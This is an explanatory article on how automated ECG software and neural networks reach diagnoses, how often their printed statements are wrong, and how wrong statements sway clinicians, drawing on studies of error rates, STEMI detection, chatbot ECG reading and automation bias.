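# How wrong automated ECG readings mislead clinicians

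## What does an ECG machine print, and how does it reach its diagnosis?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is one of the most common tests in medicine, and clinicians use it to find heart attacks, abnormal rhythms and faults in how electrical signals travel through the heart. Most ECG machines contain software that analyses the tracing and prints a diagnosis above it (the automated statement), such as "normal ECG" or "atrial fibrillation". In *The Computerized ECG*, Smulyan (2018) writes that computers in the United States produce more than 100 million of these readings a year, and that they save physicians time and get most normal ECGs right. Some automated statements are wrong, however, and the clinician who interprets the ECG (the reader) sees them on the same sheet as the tracing.

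Macfarlane and Kennedy (2021), in *Automated ECG Interpretation*, date the software's beginnings to 1957, when Hubert Pipberger's laboratory at a veterans' hospital in Washington began converting ECGs into computer data. By about 1971, Glasgow Royal Infirmary was using a small computer for routine readings, with one technician at the tape recorder and another at the oscilloscope. Microprocessors later made it possible to interpret ECGs at the bedside. The first bedside machines were roughly the size of a washing machine and needed minutes for each tracing. An ordinary PC can now analyse 50 ECGs in a second.

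### What the tracing records

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes, four on the limbs and six across the chest. The machine derives twelve leads from them. Each lead is a voltage difference across the body that shows the same heartbeat from a different angle. The recording usually lasts ten seconds.

A healthy heartbeat leaves a regular sequence of marks. The P wave, a small bump, appears as the two upper chambers (the atria) activate. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike, follows as the much more muscular lower chambers (the ventricles) activate. The T wave, a broader hump, appears as the ventricles recover. The ST segment is the normally flat stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and a very long one signals a risk of a dangerous rhythm.

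Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm of the atria that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting and can cause bleeding. The reference table in Skyscape's *Sinoatrial Node Arrhythmias* describes its ECG pattern as irregularly spaced beats with chaotic atrial activity and no true P waves.

Heart attacks are harder to identify. When a blocked coronary artery starves the heart muscle of blood, the ST segment of the ECG often rises. A heart attack that clinicians recognise by this rise is called a STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction), and the artery needs to be reopened urgently. The STEMI criteria require a minimum elevation in millimetres, which some blocked arteries never produce. The broader term "occlusion heart attack" covers any heart attack caused by a blocked coronary artery, whether or not the ECG meets the STEMI criteria.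 A program can therefore apply the criteria correctly and still label a dangerous ECG "normal". McLaren (2022), a set of teaching cases for emergency physicians, describes a 50-year-old with chest pain on exertion whose ECG was labelled "normal". An angiogram the next day found a major coronary artery 99% blocked.

### From voltage to phrase

Conventional software follows a fixed series of steps, which *Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007) sets out on behalf of three American cardiology bodies. The machine first converts voltage into numbers; Philips (2022) reports that its own program takes 8,000 samples a second per lead. Then it filters out signals that do not come from the heart, such as the slow drift of the baseline as the patient breathes and the fast jitter from tense muscles or mains electricity.

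Filtering can distort the tracing. An older type of filter that removes slow drift can shift the ST segment and so imitate a sign of a heart attack. A filter that removes everything above 40 hertz makes the tracing look clean but blunts the QRS complexes, and Kligfield and colleagues warn that it invalidates any measurement of QRS height. They recommend that adult recordings keep frequencies up to at least 150 hertz.

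Next the program finds the beats by looking for the QRS complex, which is the easiest part to detect because it is steep and tall. It separates the dominant kind of beat from the others, aligns the dominant beats, and computes an average or median beat for each lead. Combining the beats cancels most of the random noise, and the program takes its measurements from the combined beat.

To measure a wave, the program has to locate its start and end. The end of the T wave is hard to place, and manufacturers define it differently. McLaren shows two ECGs taken 30 seconds apart from an 80-year-old who had fallen. The machine put the QT interval, corrected for heart rate, at 616 milliseconds on one and 493 on the other. The first figure would have required immediate treatment, but it was wrong because a prominent U wave (an extra wave after the T wave) had distorted the measurement.

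Finally, the program reaches a diagnosis by comparing its measurements with thresholds and combining the results in a decision tree or a set of and/or rules. Macfarlane and Kennedy give the example of a classical criterion, an upward peak of more than 1.5 millivolts in a particular limb lead, which is a sign of a thickened left ventricle. When the tracing satisfies a rule, the program selects the corresponding phrase.

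Because programs use thresholds, a tiny difference in measurement can change the phrase the machine prints. Macfarlane and Kennedy describe how Jim Bailey and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health tested this in the early 1970s. They took ECGs sampled 1,000 times a second and split each into two versions of the same heartbeats, one made of the odd-numbered samples and one of the even-numbered. The two programs they tested gave similar interpretations for only 49.8% and 79.7% of the pairs. Those programs are long gone, but measurements still vary between programs. Around 2012, four manufacturers ran their software on the same 600 ECGs, and all four produced different measurements. Some programs reduce the problem by using statistics to compute a probability or a point score from many measurements at once. Kligfield and colleagues consider these more reproducible, but note that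 they too may end in a cut-off.

A simplified rule for diagnosing atrial fibrillation requires that the intervals between QRS complexes vary and that the program has detected no consistent P waves. Suppose that four successive intervals last 0.80, 0.62, 0.98 and 0.80 seconds, which meets the first condition. The program then searches the stretch before each QRS complex for a P wave and finds nothing that stands out from the noise. This meets the second condition, so the machine prints "atrial fibrillation".

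This is correct for a patient who has atrial fibrillation, but a patient with a normal rhythm, a few premature beats and a tremor can produce the same result. The premature beats make the intervals uneven, and the tremor hides the small P waves under jitter of about the same height. Averaging helps less here than it does with the shape of the QRS complex, because a rhythm diagnosis depends on what changes from one beat to the next. McLaren attributes many false rhythm statements to the difficulty of identifying small deflections between QRS complexes, which may be P waves, parts of T waves, pacemaker spikes or artefact. A program can also mistake an abnormal rhythm for a normal one. In atrial flutter, a fast, regular rhythm related to atrial fibrillation, it may treat the flutter waves as P waves and report a rhythm that is fast but otherwise normal.

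Some errors arise before the software starts. Chest electrodes placed as little as 2 centimetres off can create false signs of an old heart attack. Kligfield and colleagues cite evidence that misplaced chest electrodes change the automated statement in up to 6% of recordings.

### What a neural network does differently

Newer programs use neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written criteria. Developers collect many ECGs, sometimes about a million, each with a label such as "atrial fibrillation". Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The input may be the raw tracing or the same measurements that a conventional program uses. *Overview of featurization techniques* (2021) contrasts the older and newer programs mainly by how they handle this input.

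Given a new ECG, the network produces a score for each diagnosis, commonly between 0 and 1. The developers choose a threshold, and the software converts any score above it into a phrase. With a threshold of 0.5, the software prints "atrial fibrillation" for a score of 0.51 or 0.99 and nothing for 0.49. A lower threshold would catch more true cases but raise more false alarms. In 2021 Macfarlane and Kennedy knew of no commercial system that let its users change the threshold. So the reader of a network's output may well see only a phrase, as with a rule-based program, but with no written rule behind it.

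The labels used to train a network matter as much as its mathematics. They often come from hospital archives in which cardiologists have checked each ECG. Macfarlane and Kennedy conclude that a network trained this way cannot inherently do better than cardiologists, though they concede that others disagree. If a cardiologist left an older program's mistake uncorrected, the archive records it as a correct answer, and the network can learn it.

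### What is on the printout, and what is missing

A typical printout shows the twelve leads on a grid. Above them it lists the heart rate, the durations of the main waves and intervals, and the electrical axis (the overall direction in which the current spreads). Some systems also list the height and duration of every wave in every lead. ZOLL's *12SL Wave Measurement* describes such a table and refers readers to a separate physician's guide to interpret it.

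The machine prints one or more automated statements beside the measurements. Many machines add an overall grade such as "abnormal ECG", and some also mark urgency. Philips (2019) describes software with "Critical Value" statements for conditions that need immediate attention. Until a physician signs the reading, the printout often also carries the word "unconfirmed", whether or not the automated statements are correct.

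Five things are usually absent:

- The probability that the statement is correct. Pipberger's early program did supply one, a number between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis, with all the numbers adding up to 1. This had an awkward effect: if a later ECG showed a second abnormality, the probability of the first one fell, even though it had not gone away.
- The criteria that the tracing met. There are partial exceptions, since at least one widely used program names in brackets the voltage rule behind a statement about a thickened left ventricle.
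- The alternatives. A phrase such as "atrial fibrillation" comes without the next most likely rhythm.
- The known error rate for that statement. Manufacturers do measure it, and the guide to the software of Mortara Instrument has tables of sensitivity, specificity and predictive accuracy. But a clinician at the bedside would need the manual to hand, and the right edition of it: GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) applies to version 23 of the program and to no earlier one.
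- A comparison with the patient's earlier tracings. Here the sources differ. Kligfield and colleagues write that software often compares a tracing with earlier ones from the same system, while McLaren counts the inability to do so among the limits of computer interpretation. Both may be right, because the comparison is only possible where the same system holds the older ECG.

"Little explanation" is shorthand for this condition: a diagnosis without its probability, its criteria, its rivals, its error rate or the patient's previous ECGs.

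### Measures of accuracy, and the human check

Three measures describe how accurate a printed statement is. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition for whom the machine prints the statement. Specificity is the share of people without the condition for whom it does not. Positive predictive value is the share of people with the printed statement who have the condition, which is what a clinician reading the printout wants to know.

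The positive predictive value can be poor even when sensitivity and specificity seem good. Macfarlane and Kennedy imagine 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have an abnormality, and a program with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Abnormality present | Abnormality absent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine prints the statement | 400 | 1,900 |
| Machine does not print it | 100 | 7,600 |

The machine prints the statement 2,300 times and is right 400 times, a positive predictive value of 17.4%. In general terms, where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition:

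positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If half of the 10,000 patients had the abnormality, the same program would be right 80% of the time. The same phrase can therefore be more reliable on a cardiac ward than in a screening clinic, and the printout doesn't show the difference. In *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, Shah and Rubin (2007) examined statements about non-sinus rhythms, which do not start in the heart's natural pacemaker. Sensitivity was 72% and specificity 93%, but the positive predictive value was only 59.3%, so about four in ten of these statements were wrong.

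Manufacturers and professional bodies rely on over-reading to catch such errors: a clinician reviews the automated statement and confirms or corrects it. Kligfield and colleagues require this for every computer-based report. Philips concedes in a guide for physicians that "no automated analysis is completely reliable". The US clearance text for the company's algorithm, which Innolitics reproduces, describes the output as advisory and leaves it to a qualified physician to validate or change it.

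This check works only if the physician is ready to contradict the machine's statement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. With an ECG, that information is often the tracing itself, printed just below the statement. A physician shows automation bias if they could find a P wave before every beat but still sign off "atrial fibrillation" because the machine printed it.

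## How often are automated statements wrong, and about what?

In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) found that one model of ECG machine misread about 39% of ECGs, meaning that it missed an abnormality or reported one that was absent. A physician who signed every automated statement unchanged would repeat those errors. The researchers recorded ECGs from 526 adults in Poland who had reported various heart complaints, all on the same model (a Cardioexpress SL12 from Spacelabs Healthcare). Specially trained medical students read the tracings, and two cardiologists then checked them without seeing the automated statements.

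The researchers found that the machine misread 208 of 526 ECGs (39.5%). They specified the type of error for only 193 of the 208, so the percentages for each type are based on those 193. The machine missed something on 112 of them (58%) and reported something that wasn't there on 111 (57.5%). These counts add up to 223, 30 more than 193, so at least 30 ECGs contained both types of error.

A single printout can easily report a disease the patient doesn't have and miss one that is present, because it usually contains several statements and must include a rhythm diagnosis. One 78-year-old man had first-degree atrioventricular block, a delay in the signal's passage from the atria to the ventricles, but the machine printed "atrial fibrillation" and didn't mention the block.

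The table below gives the counts as shares of all 526 patients. These shares are slightly too low because the breakdown omits 15 misread ECGs. An ECG can appear in more than one row.

| What the machine got wrong | Reported but absent | Present but missed |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of poor blood supply to the heart muscle (ischaemia) | 31 (5.9%) | 43 (8.2%) |
| Faults in electrical conduction | 42 (8.0%) | 28 (5.3%) |
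| Rhythm | 41 (7.8%) | 33 (6.3%) |
| Enlarged or thickened chambers | 4 (0.8%) | 18 (3.4%) |
| Other | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (0.6%) |

Kraik and colleagues state in their discussion that the machine missed ischaemia in over 22% of the patients who had it, but the 43 missed cases are 22% of the misread ECGs. Readers cannot calculate the sensitivity without the number of patients who had ischaemia. The abstract also gives 28% for falsely reported rhythm disorders, but the count of 41 out of 193 is 21%.

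The software misread 46% of ECGs from people aged 60 or over and 32% from younger people. Sex and body mass index had no significant effect on the overall error rate. These figures come from one manufacturer's software, used on people who already had symptoms. A screening clinic with another machine could see quite different rates.

### False alarms

A false alarm is a reading that reports a disease the patient doesn't have. Rare, serious diagnoses are especially prone to false alarms because the rarer a disease is, the smaller the share of positive readings that are correct (the positive predictive value). Kraik and colleagues cite a study of 2,072 ECGs by Guglin and Thatai (2006) in which the software diagnosed an acute heart attack 19 times and was right 8 times. Three of the 11 false alarms came from early repolarisation, a usually harmless pattern in which the ST segment is raised.

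Software also makes mistakes about rhythm. In Shah and Rubin's study, it failed to recognise normal (sinus) rhythm in 87 of the 1,753 ECGs that had it, or 5%. Kraik and colleagues cite a 2012 study of 1,057 ECGs in which software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation 98 times and missed it 119 times. The Polish machine also misread pacemaker activity, mistaking atrial pacing for atrial flutter in one patient and ventricular pacing for premature beats in two others.

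A sample from Northern Ireland contains false alarms about heart attacks in much larger numbers. Iftikhar, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, studied 1,464 patients whom Altnagelvin Hospital declined for emergency artery opening between 2015 and 2017. According to the authors, none of them was having a STEMI. The software had suggested an acute heart attack in 722 (49%). The specialist nurses who took the referrals had suggested one in 634 (43%), often in different patients. Nurses and software agreed in 54% of cases, which gives a kappa of 0.08. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance: 0 is what chance alone would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.)

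That 49% can't be used to estimate how often the software raises false alarms in general. Paramedics had referred these patients partly because of their ECGs, and the patients with a genuine STEMI had left the sample for treatment, so false alarms were overrepresented among those who remained. The researchers also sorted dozens of phrases into "suggests a heart attack" and "does not". They put "inferior infarct" in the first group, though the phrase can also describe an old scar.

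### "Normal" over a blocked artery

The machine can also make the opposite error and print "normal" above a dangerous tracing. This false reassurance may do more harm than a false alarm, because nothing on the printout prompts a second look, and some researchers have argued that physicians need not review "normal" ECGs straight away.

*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* (2025) describes 42 patients with occlusion heart attacks for whom conventional software had called at least one ECG normal. In 37 of them (88%), the software called the first ECG normal. In 26 of the 42, an angiogram (an X-ray of the coronary arteries taken with injected dye) later showed no flow through the responsible artery.

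Most of these tracings were abnormal in ways that the STEMI criteria do not cover. Of the 57 ECGs that the software called normal or "otherwise normal", 46 showed a slight rise of the ST segment below the millimetre threshold. The same number had reciprocal changes (mirror-image dips or flattening in leads that view the heart from the opposite side). Four ECGs did meet the STEMI criteria, so calling them normal was a clear failure of the program. The other errors mostly reflect the rule it was following.

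The 88% does not measure how often a "normal" reading is wrong. Most of the cases came from a teaching blog by Stephen Smith, an emergency physician in Minneapolis, and a case qualified only if he had recognised the heart attack on an ECG that the software had called normal. Measuring how often "normal" is wrong would require taking everyone whose ECG the software labelled "normal" and counting how many had a blocked artery. The paper cites one very large older study in which 7.9% of all acute heart attacks had a "normal" ECG. That figure includes heart attacks without a blocked artery, and the authors expect the share to be much lower among those with a persistently blocked artery.

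They also ran the ECGs through Queen of Hearts, a neural network made by the Slovak company Powerful Medical, which flagged an occlusion on 34 of the 42 first ECGs (81%). This result needs the same caution, because Smith had already found all of these heart attacks on an ECG by eye, so an expert could read the tracings. The sample also included no healthy patients, so the network's false-alarm rate can't be calculated. Smith and two co-authors hold shares in Powerful Medical, and the two co-authors also work for it.

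### STEMI: from conventional software to neural networks

One often-quoted result for conventional software comes from 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, half of them with a STEMI. Iftikhar and colleagues report that the software identified 58 of the 100 STEMIs (58% sensitivity) and raised no false alarms on the other 100 tracings (100% specificity). The most common printouts for the missed STEMIs were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed", so the software often gave no specific diagnosis.

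The perfect specificity is uncertain, because zero errors in 100 tracings are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. If 20 of 1,000 people with chest pain had a STEMI, the software would find about 12 of them and, at a 4% false-alarm rate, wrongly flag about 39 of the other 980. The review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that conventional programs range from 62% to 93% in sensitivity to STEMI and from 89% to 99% in specificity.

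Neural networks have produced higher sensitivities in recent studies, three of which tested Queen of Hearts. All three used data from patients for whom staff had activated the catheterisation laboratory, which means calling in the team that performs the angiogram and opens the artery. The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025) summarises a registry of 1,032 such patients at three US hospitals, 601 of whom had a STEMI. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) examined 304 activations at a hospital in Houston. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Sharkey, Herman and colleagues, 2026) had the largest sample, with 2,523 patients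 from three centres in the Midwest.

| Study | Network: sensitivity / specificity | Comparison: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| US registry (American College of Cardiology) | 92% / 81% | Human triage: 71% / 29% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 89% / 73% | STEMI criteria: 68% / 52% |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 94% / 80% | None |

The registry compared the network with human triage of the first ECG, not with the software in ECG machines (CRTonline, 2025), so it is weak evidence that new software is better than old software. The Houston comparison comes closer to testing this, because conventional programs are built around the STEMI criteria.

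The registry's numbers are also inconsistent. CRTonline reports that among the 431 patients without a STEMI, the network produced 34 false activations and human triage produced 180. Those counts correspond to specificities of 92% and 58%, but the table gives 81% and 29%. The network has the higher specificity in both versions, by 34 percentage points according to the counts and 52 according to the table.

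A deeper problem is that all three samples omit heart attacks that nobody suspected, because these never led to an activation. Cooper and colleagues warn that such a sample cannot show the sensitivity of routine care, so routine care cannot be fairly compared with the network. The network's 92% also applies only to patients in whom someone already suspected a heart attack. The three studies are not fully independent either. The Houston hospital is one of the registry's three sites and the study periods overlap, so some patients probably appear in both the Houston study and the registry.

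In all three studies, researchers ran the network retrospectively on stored ECGs, and no clinician acted on the result. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a 2026 review, therefore calls the registry's gains "modeled rather than observed". Powerful Medical, which makes the network, was involved in all three studies. Its co-founder and chief medical officer, Robert Herman, led the registry study and co-wrote the Midwestern one. In Houston, the company ran the ECGs through the network without access to the patients' clinical results.

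Sharkey and colleagues also show that even a good network can often be wrong when it reports "no occlusion". Their sensitivity and specificity come from 2,076 patients with a heart attack and a responsible artery, and 133 with neither. The "no occlusion" output was wrong in 128 cases and right in 106, a negative predictive value of 45%. The value was this low because 94% of the people in this comparison were having a heart attack. The same output would be far more reliable in an ordinary emergency department, where most people with chest pain are not having one.

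The network misreads some kinds of ECG more often than others. In the Midwest, it detected only 20 of the 35 heart attacks in patients with left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that distorts the ST segment. In Houston, it correctly dismissed all seven false alarms that arose from the same fault. A tendency to classify ECGs with this pattern as "no occlusion" could explain both results. The network also did poorly on ECGs taken after a cardiac arrest, recognising only 9 of Houston's 16 false alarms.

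### General-purpose language models

A clinician can photograph an ECG and ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT for a diagnosis. These chatbots are a different technology from the networks above, which developers train on ECGs for a specific task.

*Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, 2026) tested six such models on 70 ECGs from consecutive patients on a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen, with the machine's own statements removed from the images. Each model answered nine questions per ECG, and its answers were checked against a reading agreed by two physicians. ChatGPT-5 did best, with 78% of its answers correct, but "no" was the right answer to most questions for most patients, so a model could get most answers right by always answering "no". Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this. A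 model that always answers "no" scores 50% on it, and the six models scored between 50% and 62%. None found more than one of the nine cases of atrial fibrillation, and the best found 3 of the 14 tracings with ST changes that suggested ischaemia.

Newer models have not done clearly better. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* (2026) covers five, including ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model read 13 ECGs five times. They gave the correct answer in 52% to 65% of cases, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 76%. On the ST segment and T wave, where signs of a heart attack appear, the models were correct in 20% to 42% of cases.

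Asking a model the same question repeatedly did not guard against errors. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most consistent answers but had the lowest accuracy, so it often repeated the same mistake. ERNIE 5.0 had the highest accuracy, but its answers to the same ECG varied about as much as chance would predict. The study used only 13 ECGs, and its authors, who work mainly in plastic surgery and nuclear medicine, set the reference answers themselves from tracings that clinicians had already interpreted.

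Language models can also raise false alarms. Powerful Medical (2025) describes a study of 97 patients resuscitated from cardiac arrest in which ChatGPT had a specificity near zero, meaning it reported a heart attack in almost everyone who wasn't having one. The company sells a competing product, but Lee (2025) also found that ChatGPT and Gemini were worse than a dedicated ECG tool at recognising heart attacks. Developers replace these models every few months, so each result holds only for the version tested. No published evidence yet supports using a chatbot to check a printed statement.

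### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Guglin and Thatai found errors in 206 of 2,072 ECGs (10%), and Kraik and colleagues found them in 39.5% of theirs. Neither the pooled rate (16%) nor the average of the two percentages (25%) describes any machine or clinic, because the studies used different software on different patients almost twenty years apart. The error rate also depends on how small a discrepancy counts as an error.

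Patient selection alone can greatly change measured accuracy. The STEMI criteria illustrate this well because they are a fixed rule, so software versions can't explain differences between studies. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier study of 2,222 patients with suspected heart attacks, in which the criteria had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 98%. In their own sample of laboratory activations, sensitivity was 68% and specificity was 52%. Staff often activate the laboratory because an ECG looks like a STEMI, so such a sample contains many tracings that meet the criteria, whether or not an artery is blocked. This raises the sensitivity and lowers the specificity. For neural networks, the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* suggests that results also vary between studies because the networks differ in design and training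 data.

Studies also define "wrong" differently. Many use an expert's reading as the reference, and experts differ. The two physicians in Göttingen gave the same answer to 97.3% of the questions, with the lowest agreement, 94.2%, on ST changes. They answered nine questions on each of 70 ECGs, so they gave different answers about 17 times. If each disagreement fell on a different ECG, they disagreed on 24% of the ECGs. Kraik and colleagues counted an ECG as misread if any part of its interpretation was wrong. By that standard, one cardiologist would "misread" a fair number of ECGs if another's readings were the reference. Some of the 39% that Kraik and colleagues counted as misread may therefore be ordinary disagreement between competent readers, though their paper gives no way to tell how much.

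An angiogram avoids this problem but has others. A clot can dissolve before the patient reaches the laboratory, so an ECG may correctly show a blockage that no longer appears on the angiogram. Other conditions, such as inflammation of the heart muscle, can raise the ST segment and damage the heart while the arteries stay open. In Sharkey and colleagues' study, the network flagged a blocked artery in 193 of 314 patients who had heart damage but no artery responsible for it. The researchers left all 314 out of their accuracy figures, reasoning that no known ECG criteria reliably separate such patients from those with a blocked artery. If the 193 count as false alarms, the network's specificity falls from 80% to 51%.

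## Do clinicians read an ECG worse when the automated statement is wrong?

Clinicians often adopt a wrong automated statement, and on average they read the ECG somewhat worse with one than with no statement. In the experiments that allow this comparison, accuracy falls by roughly 6 to 8 percentage points. The much larger drops of 43% and 59% in the literature are differences between readings with a wrong statement and readings with a correct one. Correct statements improve accuracy, so whether automated statements help overall depends on how often they are right and which patients they get wrong.

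### Residents who made the machine's mistakes unaided

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, ran a randomised crossover trial in which 30 residents (doctors in specialist training) read a set of 23 ECGs. Each resident worked both with and without the automated statement, in random order. Because some residents read ECGs far better than others, the trial compared each resident's readings with the statement to their own readings without it.

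| | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the statement was correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Accuracy where the statement was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreement with the wrong statement | 34.6% | 67.7% |

The 34.6% is the share of cases in which residents made the same mistake as the software without seeing its statement. Doctors can misread a tracing for the same reason software does, for example because a tremor hides the P waves.

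The wrong statement accounts for only the increase over this baseline, which is 33.1 points of the 67.7%, or about half. Similarly, a doctor's signature under a wrong statement in a hospital record doesn't prove that the statement misled the doctor, who might have made the same error reading the tracing without it.

Accuracy fell by 8.4 points, much less than agreement with the wrong statement rose. With that statement showing, the two measures add up to 116%, so they can't be shares of the same answers. Presumably a resident could agree with a false statement and still earn credit for other findings on the same ECG. Some of the residents swayed by the statement would probably have given a different wrong answer without it, which would raise agreement without lowering accuracy.

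The fall in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.131). If wrong statements had no effect on accuracy, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 13 times in 100. A rough 95% range, calculated from the p-value, runs from a gain of 2 or 3 points to a loss of 19. The trial is good evidence that residents repeat the machine's errors, but weak evidence of how much accuracy they lose as a result.

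### Fellows with deliberately wrong proposals

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest experiment, which took place at the University Hospital in Brno. The participants were 30 junior fellows, on average in their third year of postgraduate training. Half were training in cardiology and half in haematology, oncology, gastroenterology or general internal medicine. All worked emergency department shifts, where they regularly had to read ECGs.

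The researchers chose 100 ECGs from 12 diagnostic classes, including 11 normal tracings and 23 that showed life-threatening conditions. Three experienced cardiologists agreed on the right diagnosis for each. The researchers then removed the machine's statements and measurements from the printouts to control what the fellows saw.

Every fellow read all 100 ECGs in each of three phases, which makes 9,000 readings. In the first phase they saw only the tracing and wrote down a diagnosis. In the second they also saw one proposed diagnosis, which they could either confirm or replace with their own. Half of these proposals were intentionally wrong. Half the fellows did the first phase before the second and half did them in the opposite order, with four weeks in between and no feedback on their answers. (In the last phase, which tested a different display, they chose among four proposals.)

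The fellows accepted most of the correct proposals and a substantial minority of the wrong ones:

| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct proposal | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Agreed with a wrong proposal | 30.7% | 42.3% |

Each group read 750 ECGs with a wrong proposal. The cardiology fellows accepted about 230 of the wrong proposals and the others about 317. Both groups were at least twice as likely to accept a correct proposal as a wrong one, so they can't have been copying blindly. Novotny and colleagues therefore overstate their finding when they write that fellows very often accepted proposals "regardless of whether they were correct or incorrect".

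The difference between 30.7% and 42.3% favours cardiology training but was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). With 15 people in each group, a few unusually trusting or sceptical fellows can shift the average considerably. The results are consistent with specialist training having either a protective effect or no effect.

These percentages also lack the baseline that the residents' trial had. Some fellows would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without a proposal, and the paper gives no count of them. Such cases may be less common than among the residents, because the researchers invented the wrong proposals. When software misreads an ECG, it is usually because something on the tracing resembles the diagnosis it prints, whereas an invented error may fit the tracing badly and be easier to reject. That could be one reason fellows accepted wrong proposals less often than residents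 agreed with wrong statements.

### What the drops of 43% and 59% measure

In *Automation bias in medicine*, Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) report that when the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy dropped by 43.20% for cardiology fellows and 58.95% for other fellows. Their paper reanalyses the same 9,000 readings from Brno and includes no new experiment.

The abstract doesn't give the accuracies behind the two figures, which makes them easy to misread. *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, a 2018 conference talk on the same data, reports those accuracies. Cardiology fellows were right in 84.86% of readings when the proposal was correct and 41.66% when it was wrong. The other fellows were right in 86.38% and 27.43%. The differences are exactly 43.20 and 58.95, so the two figures are drops in percentage points. The relative drops would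 be 51% and 68%.

Each drop compares accuracy with a wrong proposal to accuracy with a correct one, so it combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Isolating the harm requires the fellows' accuracy with no proposal. An earlier paper by the same team, Novotny, Bond and colleagues' *Data analysis of diagnostic accuracies in 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation* (2015), gives unaided accuracy for 15 cardiology fellows and 14 others who read 100 ECGs.

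| Fully correct readings | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| With a correct proposal | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| With no proposal (2015 paper) | 48.9% | 35.9% |
| With a wrong proposal | 41.7% | 27.4% |

By these numbers, a wrong proposal lowered the cardiology fellows' scores by about 7 points and the others' by about 8. Most of the headline drop reflects how much a correct proposal helped.

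The 2015 readings may not be exactly the same as those of the first phase, because the 2015 paper has one fewer fellow. Comparing odds suggests that they are at least close. The 2017 paper reports that the odds of a correct reading (correct readings divided by incorrect ones) were 1.40 times as high with no proposal as with a wrong one, which appears to be the reference condition. The percentages in the table give ratios of 1.34 for cardiology fellows and 1.48 for the others, one on each side of 1.40.

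The researchers' scoring probably exaggerates the gain from correct proposals. They marked an answer "almost correct" rather than "correct" if the fellow found the essential diagnosis but omitted minor details. A fellow who confirmed a correct proposal automatically had the complete wording, while an unaided fellow had to write everything out. If "almost correct" answers count as right, the unaided figures in the 2015 paper rise to 70.1% for cardiology fellows and 55.0% for the others. The gain from a correct proposal could then be as small as 15 points for cardiology fellows and 31 for the others, instead of 36 and 50.

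The accuracy figures also show that fellows could reject a wrong proposal and still not know what the ECG showed. Cardiology fellows dismissed 69.3% of the wrong proposals but gave a fully correct diagnosis in 41.7% of all readings with a wrong proposal, so about four in ten dismissals ended in an incomplete or wrong answer. Among the other fellows, about half did.

### Readers' confidence

A wrong statement that made readers unsure could prompt them to ask a colleague. The Brno fellows rated their confidence in every reading from 1 to 10, and the ratings changed only slightly. The averages below are for readings that the fellows got right.

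| Mean confidence in correct readings | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| With a correct proposal | 8.40 | 7.47 |
| With no proposal | 7.95 | 6.96 |
| With a wrong proposal | 7.76 | 7.05 |

Fellows became about half a point more confident when the machine agreed with them. When it contradicted fellows who were right, their average confidence was slightly lower in one group and slightly higher in the other than with no proposal. The 2018 talk reports that across all readings, including those the fellows got wrong, confidence was about one point lower when the proposal was wrong. Fellows apparently sensed some conflict between the tracing and the proposal, but not enough for their confidence ratings to serve as a warning.

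Fellows' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy even without automated proposals. Novotny and colleagues measured how closely the two were related with a rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. When fellows read unaided, the correlation was 0.21 both for cardiology fellows and for the others. With wrong proposals, it fell to 0.12 for cardiology fellows and 0.15 for the others. (The paper's abstract gives the unaided correlation as about 2, which is impossible and must be a misprint for 0.2.)

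Bond and colleagues conclude that wrong automated statements make a reader's confidence less reliable. Their correlations show a small effect of this kind. In the original analysis, however, the confidence of fellows from outside cardiology correlated with their accuracy no more strongly when the statement was correct (0.12) than when it was wrong (0.15).

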